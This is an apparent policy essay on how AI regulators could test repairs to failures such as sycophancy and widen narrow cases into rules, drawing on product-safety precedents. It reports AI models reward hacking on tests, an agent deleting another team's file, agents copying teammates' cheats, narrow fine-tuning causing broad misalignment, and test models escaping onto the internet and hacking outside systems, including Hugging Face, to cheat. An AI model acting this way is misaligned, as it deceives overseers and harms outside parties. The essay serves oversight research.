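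OpenAI explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

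Restoring an old version is probably the most reliable way to repair a model, because it removes everything the update added. But it also restores whatever sycophancy the old version had, and the company will eventually want to replace that version. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour.

Sycophancy was still common in September 2026, when *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who pushed back or pleaded. Depending on the model, responses were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 scenarios. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 27%. Nobody has published results for OpenAI's April 2025 model on the same scenarios, so these figures can't show whether the company's models have improved.

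An audit of Google's Gemini models gives a better comparison between versions. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy and had a model score them from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Across all test conditions, the best Gemini 3.0 model averaged 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. The exact scores should be treated with caution because Keough worked alone and used one of the tested Gemini models as the judge. Still, an agency that stopped testing after Gemini 2.0 would have missed the increase in Gemini 2.5.

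Sycophancy doesn't seem to be getting steadily worse across the market. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend.

A sycophantic model can do less harm than its replies suggest. In an experiment with 1,500 people making mostly economic decisions, the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial preference than against it. Yet participants who began with opposite preferences ended up closer together if they used the chatbot than if they didn't. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect. People with delusions may react very differently, but an agency shouldn't assume that halving the number of sycophantic replies halves the harm.

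Another comparison is *reward hacking*, a form of cheating in which an agent passes a task's checks without doing what the task was for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, such as searching online for a ready-made answer against the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported attempts in 14.1% of 475 tests of GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that small could be due to chance, so there is little sign of progress over those three versions. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating.

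Newer models vary far more in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces or similar settings, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

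The low scores show that developers can build capable agents that rarely cheat on this test, which makes it harder for a company with a high score to call the failure unavoidable. They don't show which training methods made the difference. A low rate in one product also doesn't carry over to a company's other products. Gray Swan's reports on two Google models, dated six days apart in November, give rates of 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. An agency that had negotiated a repair for Neon alone would have had to test Hydrogen separately.

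### Close variants

A developer can easily make a model answer one notorious prompt correctly, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this often won't be enough to repair the failure. The test has 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has one question and three close variants that change the names, the order or the picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of an image have no steam rising from them.

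The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%. Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers, since a model that is right 99% of the time will get 16 independent answers all right only about 85% of the time. But about half of the shortfall, averaged over all 18 models, came from questions a model got wrong every time.

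Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other variants in its group. Each of the top 12 models had trouble with just one of the four variants in 61% to 85% of the groups where it had any failure. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together drew 11 wrong answers. An agency that tested only one of those three would have concluded that nearly every model was fine.

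Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so their results overstate how often models fail simple questions in general. They also didn't test any repairs. Even so, the uneven results within groups suggest that a company could fix a model's answer to the question in a complaint without fixing its answers to related questions.

Safety tests have the same weakness. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) produced 20 versions of each of 160 dangerous requests, changing only the formatting and framing, and tried them on 11 open models, most of them small. Most models' overall safety scores varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and one model's varied by 20. These models are much weaker than today's best, for which the effect may be larger or smaller.

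### Repairs that move the harm

Pulipaka and colleagues also found that reducing sycophancy can make another failure more common. They gave each model a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company sets before a conversation begins, that told it to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight models. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the models more often ignored or distorted what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances, which a test for sycophancy alone would have missed. The increase was statistically significant for five of the eight.

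They then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and appropriate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. The table shows the results for two. "Cold" means the model failed to acknowledge accurately what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choice.

| Share of scenarios failed | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
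| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

For Gemini, the accuracy prompt reduced sycophantic failures by 57 percentage points and increased cold ones by 36. If both kinds of failure were equally harmful and both kinds of scenario equally common, displacement would be about 64% for Gemini and about 60% for GPT-6 Astra. On the same assumptions, the balanced prompt would do roughly twice as much good overall for Gemini as the accuracy prompt, even though it left more sycophantic failures.

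Those assumptions are crude. Agreeing that a user's neighbours are poisoning him is probably worse than overlooking that he is frightened, although about half of the new cold failures were severe. The researchers also tuned the balanced prompt by hand on the same rules they used to score it. But their results show that how a company writes the repair can affect displacement, so an agency can try to reduce it.

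Failures can also pass from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next task, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that detects and blocks each cheat may also need to remove it from the shared record so that other agents don't copy it.

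### Small changes in training with broad effects

Companies often repair a model by training it further, which can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. When they presented the same code in training as material for a security class, the harmful answers largely disappeared.

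The side effects depend on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things directly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage also varied across test questions. An agency that checked for only one side effect could easily miss the one a repair had caused.

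Small amounts of training can also improve behaviour broadly. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a model damaged in this way. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a more recent Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that also happens in commercial products, a narrow case against cheating could prevent failures nobody has reported yet, which is the best argument that narrow cases can do more than remove one failure at a time.

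Whether a repair prevents later failures may depend on when it is made. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists in a model before the harmful training. When the researchers suppressed that pattern during training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Edits to the model's weights after training left the underlying disposition in place. The researchers had deliberately corrupted these models, so ordinary repairs may work differently. Still, an agency has reason to ask whether a company changed how it trains the model or only adjusted the finished product.

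### Testing the remedy

Engineers can certify a repaired car part with relatively few tests because they understand what makes it fail. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a crash test. A car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed, since engineers know how speed affects the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of which conversations will make a chatbot affirm a delusion, so a chatbot's passing one test is weaker evidence that it will pass the next.

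Unlike a repaired car part, a model can keep changing after a fix, and fixing one behavior can affect unrelated ones. An agency therefore can't rely on certifying a model once.

A good remedy test would measure the failure rate before the repair, using the written definition of the failure class. After the repair, it would measure the rate again on *held-out variants*, new test conversations that the company hasn't seen. If the company had seen them, it could train the model to pass the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of theirs.

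The variants should change the subject of the delusion, the language, the user's manner and the length of the conversation. Length is especially important. In the ordinary-prompt conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a test of single questions and answers would have missed them.

For agents that cheat, the test should include ways of cheating that the company's repair doesn't mention. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides a way to do this. It plants loopholes in ordinary computing tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Testers can then vary how much they tell the agent about the loopholes and see whether its instructions also prevent cheats that the instructions don't mention.

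The agency also needs to check for side effects. If the failure is affirming users' delusions, it could measure how often the chatbot is dismissive towards frightened users and how often it wrongly rejects an unusual story that is true. The results below are invented and assume 1,000 conversations for each figure.

| Share of conversations failed | Before the repair | After the repair | Next version |
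|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed delusions, conversations the company has seen | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Affirmed delusions, held-out variants | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Dismissive replies to frightened users | 2% | 9% | 8% |
| True but unusual stories wrongly rejected | 3% | 4% | 4% |

A company that published only the top row could claim to have reduced the failure by almost 90%. On the held-out variants, the reduction is less than 40%, and most of it disappears in the next version. Dismissive replies have more than quadrupled. The agency should reject this repair, though it might first run a larger test of the next version. A rise from 5% to 7% could be chance with 1,000 conversations, but probably wouldn't be with 3,000.

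A chatbot that affirms no delusions in 1,000 test conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. If users have a million similar conversations with it each week, it could fail in up to 3,000 of them, and the agency could find those failures only through the company's logs or new complaints.

Every new version needs the same test, including updates the company considers minor. OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, but it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If an order requires the company to run the test before each release, the agency should repeat a sample of the test with its own conversations. Most of the agency's work would be writing new variants before the company learns to pass the old ones.

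## How single cases grow into general rules and company oversight

The main reply to the whack-a-mole objection is that a narrow case can be a first step. An agency may learn enough from one product to write a rule for every product like it, or enough from one company's failures to justify supervising how that company works. Regulators of consumer products, medicines and cars have done this. But it often took years, and a court threw out one of the resulting rules partly because the earlier cases had worked so well.

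### Inclined sleepers: from a recall to a ban

Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in October 2009. It held a baby at a 30-degree angle, although paediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep flat on their backs. In 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a limit of five degrees for infant sleep products. Fisher-Price objected, and the agency left inclined sleepers out of the standard and set no other rule for them, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021). A Fisher-Price engineer then led the committee that wrote a voluntary standard, published in 2015, with a limit of 30 degrees.

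Companies must tell the CPSC when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". Whether a defect is that serious depends partly on how many products have it and how badly it could hurt someone. A company can report a product and still deny that anything is wrong with it. In February 2018 Fisher-Price described 14 deaths in its Rock 'n Play sleeper to the agency but denied that the sleeper had caused any of them. CPSC staff had counted 17. The company's consultants then calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. A CPSC official told the committee that the consultants had relied on sales figures and so missed many cribs that families had handed down or bought second-hand.

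Parents heard little of this because the law largely prevents the CPSC from naming a product without first consulting the manufacturer, which can sue to stop it. The agency's May 2018 alert therefore mentioned only inclined sleepers in general. Early in 2019 the agency accidentally sent *Consumer Reports* data that included product names, and the magazine linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays that April. The committee found that neither the company nor the agency had been planning a recall before the magazine contacted them.

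The case for a wider rule came largely from a $248,000 study that the CPSC commissioned. Researchers tested how babies moved in several companies' inclined products and concluded that none was safe for sleep. A baby who rolled over in one had to work harder to keep breathing and tired sooner. The danger therefore came from the incline, which all the products shared. Since proposing a much narrower rule in 2017, the CPSC had also learned of hundreds more incidents.

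In June 2021, after the House committee had announced a hearing, the CPSC issued its *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2021). It limited the angle to ten degrees in sleep products that were made for babies up to five months old and that no other standard covered. Congress then banned steeper sleepers for babies up to a year old. The ban took effect on 12 November 2022, three years and seven months after the recall and 13 years after the launch.

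When Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper, the CPSC had reports of just over 30 deaths. By January 2023 it had reports of about 100, at least eight of them after the recall, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023). So at the time of the recall, the agency knew of only about a third of the deaths that had already occurred. Fisher-Price says it couldn't confirm the circumstances or the product involved in some of the reports.

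Close variants were a problem here too. Fisher-Price had researched whether it could sell the product as a "Soother", and went on selling a rocker that CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023) associates with at least 13 more deaths. Congress anticipated some of this by covering products "designed" for sleep as well as those marketed for it. CPSC's *Ban of Inclined Sleepers for Infants* (2023) treats a design materially the same as a banned sleeper's as persuasive evidence that the product is banned too, whatever the company calls it.

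The sleepers only partly support the first-step argument. A specific case did lead to a general ban, but the earliest death in Fisher-Price's reports happened in September 2011, after the CPSC had proposed a general limit that would have ruled out the product. The agency needed evidence from a narrow case mainly because it had backed down on the broad rule.

### Magnets: when narrow cases undermine the rule

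Small, powerful magnets sold in sets of a hundred or more became popular desk toys in the United States starting in 2009. A child who swallows two of them can suffer severe injuries, because the magnets attract each other through the walls of the gut and cut off the blood supply.

The CPSC began with individual sellers. In May 2012 it required the 13 leading distributors of magnet sets to report what they knew, and by July ten had agreed to stop selling them. Americans had bought 2.7 million sets between 2009 and 2012, but sales then fell to fewer than 25,000 a year. Incidents reported directly to the agency fell from 52 in 2012 to two in 2014. In October 2014 the CPSC issued a general rule that applied the size and strength limits for children's toys to magnet sets meant for adults.

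Zen Magnets, the last distributor left, challenged the rule and won. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Ebel (2016) faulted the agency for estimating the rule's benefits from injuries up to June 2012, before its own enforcement had cut sales, without explaining why the later improvement wouldn't last. Of the 86 hospital reports behind the estimate, 77 only "possibly" involved magnet sets. The agency had also largely ignored the sets' use in teaching and research.

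The years after the ruling gave the CPSC the evidence it had lacked. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) gives these estimates of how often American emergency departments treated children and teenagers who had swallowed magnets, leaving out products that the new rule clearly didn't cover:

| Period | Cases a year |
|---|---|
| 2010–2013, before the first rule | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016, when the CPSC issued and enforced it | 1,300 |
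| 2017–2021, after the court threw it out | 2,400 |

If the lower rate had continued, there would have been about 5,500 fewer cases from 2017 to 2021. This figure probably overstates the first rule's effect. The middle period starts nine months before the CPSC issued the rule, when most distributors had already stopped selling, and hospitals usually didn't record which product a child had swallowed. Still, the rise after the ruling suggests that the narrow cases had not fixed the problem permanently.

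Internet sales help explain why. A CPSC contractor found 69 online sellers of magnet sets in late 2018. In 2020, only nine of them were still selling the sets, and 29 new sellers had appeared. An agency can't negotiate with sellers that come and go so quickly. Judge Moritz (2025) wrote in *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that an imitation can replace a recalled product as soon as the original disappears.

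The CPSC's second rule took effect in October 2022, more than ten years after it had demanded the distributors' reports. The rule covered magnetic jewellery as well as sets, and exempted magnets sold only to schools and professionals. In its main calculation, the agency counted only injuries it could link to the products covered. Those injuries cost society $51.8 million a year, while the rule would cost between $2 million and $35 million. Moritz's court upheld the rule in 2025.

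An AI agency could easily repeat the CPSC's first mistake. Suppose it persuades the main developers to stop their chatbots from affirming delusions, and the failure rate falls from 8% to 2%. A company that opposes a general rule will say the problem is gone. To justify the rule, the agency would need evidence that the improvement depends on promises that could lapse, or that new products still have the old failure rate.

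### Antidepressants: from one drug to its class

The FDA's review of antidepressants also began with a single product. In May 2003 GlaxoSmithKline gave regulators trial data on paroxetine, which it sold as Paxil. Children and teenagers taking the drug had shown more suicidal behaviour than those taking a placebo. In June the FDA advised doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to under-18s with depression, then asked other manufacturers for their data.

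No single company's trials could settle the question. If a drug raises the rate of suicidal thinking or behaviour from 2% to 4%, a trial with 100 young people in each group would be expected to produce four cases in the drug group and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,200 in each group, the expected numbers would be 88 and 44, and chance would almost certainly not explain the difference.

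By early 2004, an FDA reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, had concluded that the drugs raised the risk. Managers doubted that the companies had classified the events consistently, so they kept him from presenting his conclusion to the agency's advisers in February and had experts at Columbia University reclassify the events first. The FDA then pooled 24 trials of nine drugs. Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin (2006), who worked on the analysis at the agency, reported that patients on the drugs were 1.95 times as likely to show suicidal thinking or behaviour as those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

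In October 2004, 16 months after its advice on paroxetine, the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on every antidepressant. Only one trial, taken alone, had found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to young adults.

Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did more good than harm. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) linked falling prescriptions to a 14% rise in youth suicide in the United States between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that prescriptions had barely fallen by 2004 and that the boxed warning came only late that year. Lu and colleagues (2014) found that antidepressant use among adolescents in 11 health plans fell by 31% compared with the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. They found no change in completed suicides, and other researchers argued that psychiatric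 drug poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. In a 2024 review, Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warnings had reduced treatment and increased suicides. Most of this research compares trends before and after the warnings, so other changes in the same years may explain part of the result.

The class-wide warning also hid differences between the drugs. Fluoxetine (Prozac) had the best evidence of helping depressed children, and British regulators had exempted it in December 2003 when they advised against most similar drugs. An agency that warned the public about all chatbots because several affirm delusions could likewise drive people away from one that handles distress well. It should publish each product's results alongside any general warning.

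### Fiat Chrysler: from repeated faults to the company

In 2015 NHTSA used a series of failures to address how a whole company was managed. It examined 23 Fiat Chrysler recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. The defects had little in common, but Fiat Chrysler had handled them in similar ways. Some Ram pickups had a part that could lock the wheels, and the company had taken more than two years to produce replacements, according to Bloomberg (2015). Other Ram owners waited more than 15 months for repairs to a faulty tie rod, which is part of the steering. More than a million Jeeps were prone to deadly fires.

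Fiat Chrysler admitted that its recalls had not been prompt or effective enough and that it had not properly notified owners, dealers and NHTSA, according to MPR News' *Fiat Chrysler hit with record $105 million fine over safety recalls* (2015). NHTSA reached the $105 million total by treating the conduct as three series of violations and applying the maximum penalty of $35 million to each, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Announces Record Setting Civil Penalty in Consent Order With Chrysler* (2015).

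The consent order dealt with both the cars and the company. The Department of Transportation said owners of more than half a million vehicles with defective suspension parts could sell the vehicles back. Fiat Chrysler also had to hire a chief safety officer who would report to the chief executive (Michigan Public, 2015) and pay for an independent monitor for three years. The company could propose three candidates for monitor, but NHTSA made the final choice and could reject all three.

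Closer supervision soon revealed what no single recall had, that Fiat Chrysler had failed for years to report many deaths and injuries to NHTSA's early-warning system. By December 2015 the company had admitted this and agreed to pay another $70 million. An amendment to the order had the monitor check these reports too. It also required an outside audit that NHTSA would make public and the company could not call confidential.

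It is hard to tell how much the order improved safety because researchers had few large carmakers outside such oversight to use as a comparison. Toyota, General Motors and Honda were also under extra oversight at the time, and the four companies together accounted for more than half of US vehicle sales.

NHTSA needed the 23 recalls because carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency does not routinely inspect how they manage safety. The FDA can start with a company's manufacturing system, because US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker didn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody can find a fault in the drug itself. Inspectors check equipment, records and how the factory handles complaints. If they find serious problems, the FDA can send a warning letter, have the products seized or ask a court to supervise the company.

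In March 2005 officials seized two medicines from GlaxoSmithKline, including a slow-release version of Paxil. Some Paxil tablets could split, so a patient might swallow a piece with no active ingredient. The FDA said it knew of no injuries, but the next month the company accepted a court-supervised agreement on its factory.

An AI agency with a statute like the FDA's could inspect how a developer tests new versions without waiting for a failure. An agency with ordinary consumer protection powers is closer to NHTSA's position and would probably need several completed cases before it could justify a monitor.

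### The case that agencies get stuck on recalls

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that NHTSA's narrow cases had become a substitute for general rules. Congress created the agency's predecessor in 1966 mainly to write standards that would make every new car safer, but judges demanded a lot of evidence for those standards. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule on air bags and other automatic restraints because the agency had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court blocked much of a rule on truck brakes because NHTSA had not shown that the equipment was reliable on the road.

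Recalls were much easier to defend in court than safety standards, especially after the General Motors rulings. Judges were used to the idea that a company should fix a faulty product, while a standard imposed costs on companies that had done nothing wrong. Mashaw and Harfst argued that NHTSA therefore moved its effort from standards to recalls, although mechanical defects cause only a small share of crashes and many owners never get the repair. On this view, narrow cases endanger an agency's larger purpose because they are easier to defend.

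NHTSA's own figures give their argument some support. A 2015 agency study estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. That total includes lives saved by features that carmakers added voluntarily, so it can't all be credited to the standards, but nobody has a comparable figure for recalls. Bae and Benítez-Silva found an association between recalls and fewer accidents, which suggests that recalls help but doesn't show that they help as much as standards would have.

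Courts weren't the only reason for the shift. In 1974 Congress stopped NHTSA from requiring a device that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up, because drivers hated it. Judicial review also protected a safety standard in 1983, when the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration hadn't adequately explained why it dropped the automatic restraint rule two years earlier.

Recalls can also lead to standards. In August 2000 Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres after their treads had come apart on the road, mostly on Ford Explorers. Less than three months later a new law required tougher tyre standards, tyre-pressure warnings and the early-warning reports that Fiat Chrysler later neglected. But these requirements came from Congress after a national scandal, not from NHTSA's ordinary recall work. In a 2017 article Mashaw and Harfst argued that the agency had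 since come to rely even more on recalls and voluntary agreements.

The magnet cases fit that account well. The CPSC needed about two months to get ten distributors to stop selling the magnets, and a decade to get a rule that survived. A manager who has to show results every year will be tempted to keep choosing the faster option.

### Grok and the EU's nudification ban

The fastest move from a specific AI failure to a general rule began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking its Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't examine the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and wholly invented images.

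Regulators responded within weeks. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission began investigating X on 26 January. By then, X had limited image generation to paying users and said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

Reuters tested that fix with photographs of its own reporters, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round a few days later. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Rival chatbots refused similar requests.

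The rivals' refusals suggest that the fault lay with one company. That alone would justify a case against X and its sister company xAI, but not a rule for everyone. The argument for a wider rule came from the many small "nudify" services built for this purpose. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Like the magnet sellers, these operators can close one site and open another.

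By the end of March 2026, both the European Parliament and the EU's national governments had backed a ban, without waiting for the Commission to finish its case. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented. According to the Parliament, it applies both to tools made to produce such material and to systems whose providers haven't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Legislators added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that was already before them. It has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month.

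| Subject | First specific action | General measure | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised AI images | Investigations of X, January 2026 | EU ban, December 2026 | 11 months |
| Antidepressants | Advice on paroxetine, June 2003 | Class-wide warning, October 2004 | 16 months |
| Inclined sleepers | Rock 'n Play recall, April 2019 | US ban, November 2022 | 3 years 7 months |
| Small magnets | Demands to distributors, May 2012 | Rule that survived in court, October 2022 | 10 years 5 months |

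The EU could act quickly partly because the failure was easy to recognise, few people would defend the images, and legislators had a suitable bill at hand. It is harder to define when an AI is affirming a delusion, and a ban on doing so could catch novelists and people with unusual but true stories. "Reasonable measures" will also need interpretation, because a provider could refuse 99% of test requests and still produce thousands of images a day.

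Mashaw and Harfst might point out that the same amendment that strengthened the law against one notorious failure also postponed the AI Act's general duties for high-risk systems, which might prevent less visible failures.

### When to widen a case

These cases suggest some conditions under which an agency should consider a wider case. The numbers in the table are proposals that an agency would have to adjust to its own caseload.

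| What the agency finds | What it should examine next | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Products from three or more companies fail the same test | The whole product category | Inclined sleepers, antidepressants |
| Over a year, new products with the failure appear at least as fast as the agency removes old ones | A general rule, or the platforms that sell the products | Small magnets, nudify sites |
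| The failure returns after two repairs | How the company tests and releases new versions | Toyota's floor mats, after one failed repair |
| The company makes the same management error in three unrelated cases | Its safety management as a whole | Fiat Chrysler's late recalls |
| The company withholds or misstates safety data | Its reporting on all its products | Fiat Chrysler's missing death and injury reports |

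Before it writes a rule for a category, the agency should check that the products fail for the same reason or that one remedy would work for all of them. The sleepers met that condition because they were all inclined. If three chatbots affirm delusions for different reasons, the agency might do better to set a common limit on the failure rate and let each developer decide how to meet it.

The trigger for management errors should count how often a company mishandled a failure, not how many failures it had. Suppose developers in general report late in one case out of five. If that rate applied to everyone, a company with four cases would be late in at least three of them with a probability of

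4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 0.027

or about 3%. That is low enough to justify asking how the company decides what to report. But if ten companies each had four cases, there would be about a 24% chance that at least one of them reached three late reports through bad luck alone. The agency would therefore need more evidence before it asked for a monitor.

The agency may also have reason to widen a case if its tests show that suppressing one failure keeps producing another. It would then look at what the developer rewards in training.

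Before opening its first case, an agency should publish its thresholds for opening cases and its triggers for widening them. Once a trigger applies, officials should have a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, to widen the case or explain in writing why they won't. This deadline would make it harder for them to keep settling easy cases while putting off a general rule. Company-wide oversight also needs a time limit, such as the three years in Fiat Chrysler's order, and should be extended only if the monitor finds that the problems continue.

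## Broad inquiries, and harms that have not yet recurred

In 2026 the FTC and the EU's AI Office began asking leading AI developers about their safeguards in general, without first completing a series of narrow cases against them. Both inquiries partly concern events that could just as well have led to a narrow case.

### The summer incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had reached the internet and hacked outside organisations. According to Stan, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to cheat on the test they were taking. Neither company had planned the attacks.

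These incidents belong to the class in which agents enter outside systems without being told to. By the autumn, an agency could have counted such cases at three developers, including Google. Investigators would have needed the test logs, the design of the test environments and any alerts that staff received or missed, but both agencies asked for much more.

### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Technology leaders had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. A source quoted in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described it as a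 "broad probe".

The civil investigative demands followed on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The marketing materials could support a deception case. Privacy policies have little to do with a model escaping from a test, so the agency was evidently looking for other violations too.

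On 26 October the FTC also sent demands for testimony to executives at Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received them too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit evaluator that doesn't sell a chatbot and isn't an obvious target for consumer law. Its records might show what outside evaluators told developers about their models, and when. But evaluators may write less frankly if they expect the government to demand their notes.

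By early December the FTC had announced no findings, lawsuit or settlement. The clearest public effect so far is a warning to investors in Anthropic's IPO filing that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The breakouts may not have prompted the inquiry. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the agency opened it in the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that it began before the OpenAI incident. If they are right, the FTC began with a general concern about AI and turned to the incidents later.

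### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, says they were not so simple, and that developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions. Mätzler found the office's approach very cooperative before August.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, has described three topics:

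- **Security.** The office asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
- **External evaluation.** It wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how developers track the use of a model after its release.

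Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest account of these topics and adds that the office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. This is a lot of correspondence for an enforcement unit of a few dozen people. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. Those channels could later supply reports for narrow cases.

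Virkkunen didn't name any recipients in August. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The two American companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the office considered insufficient.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

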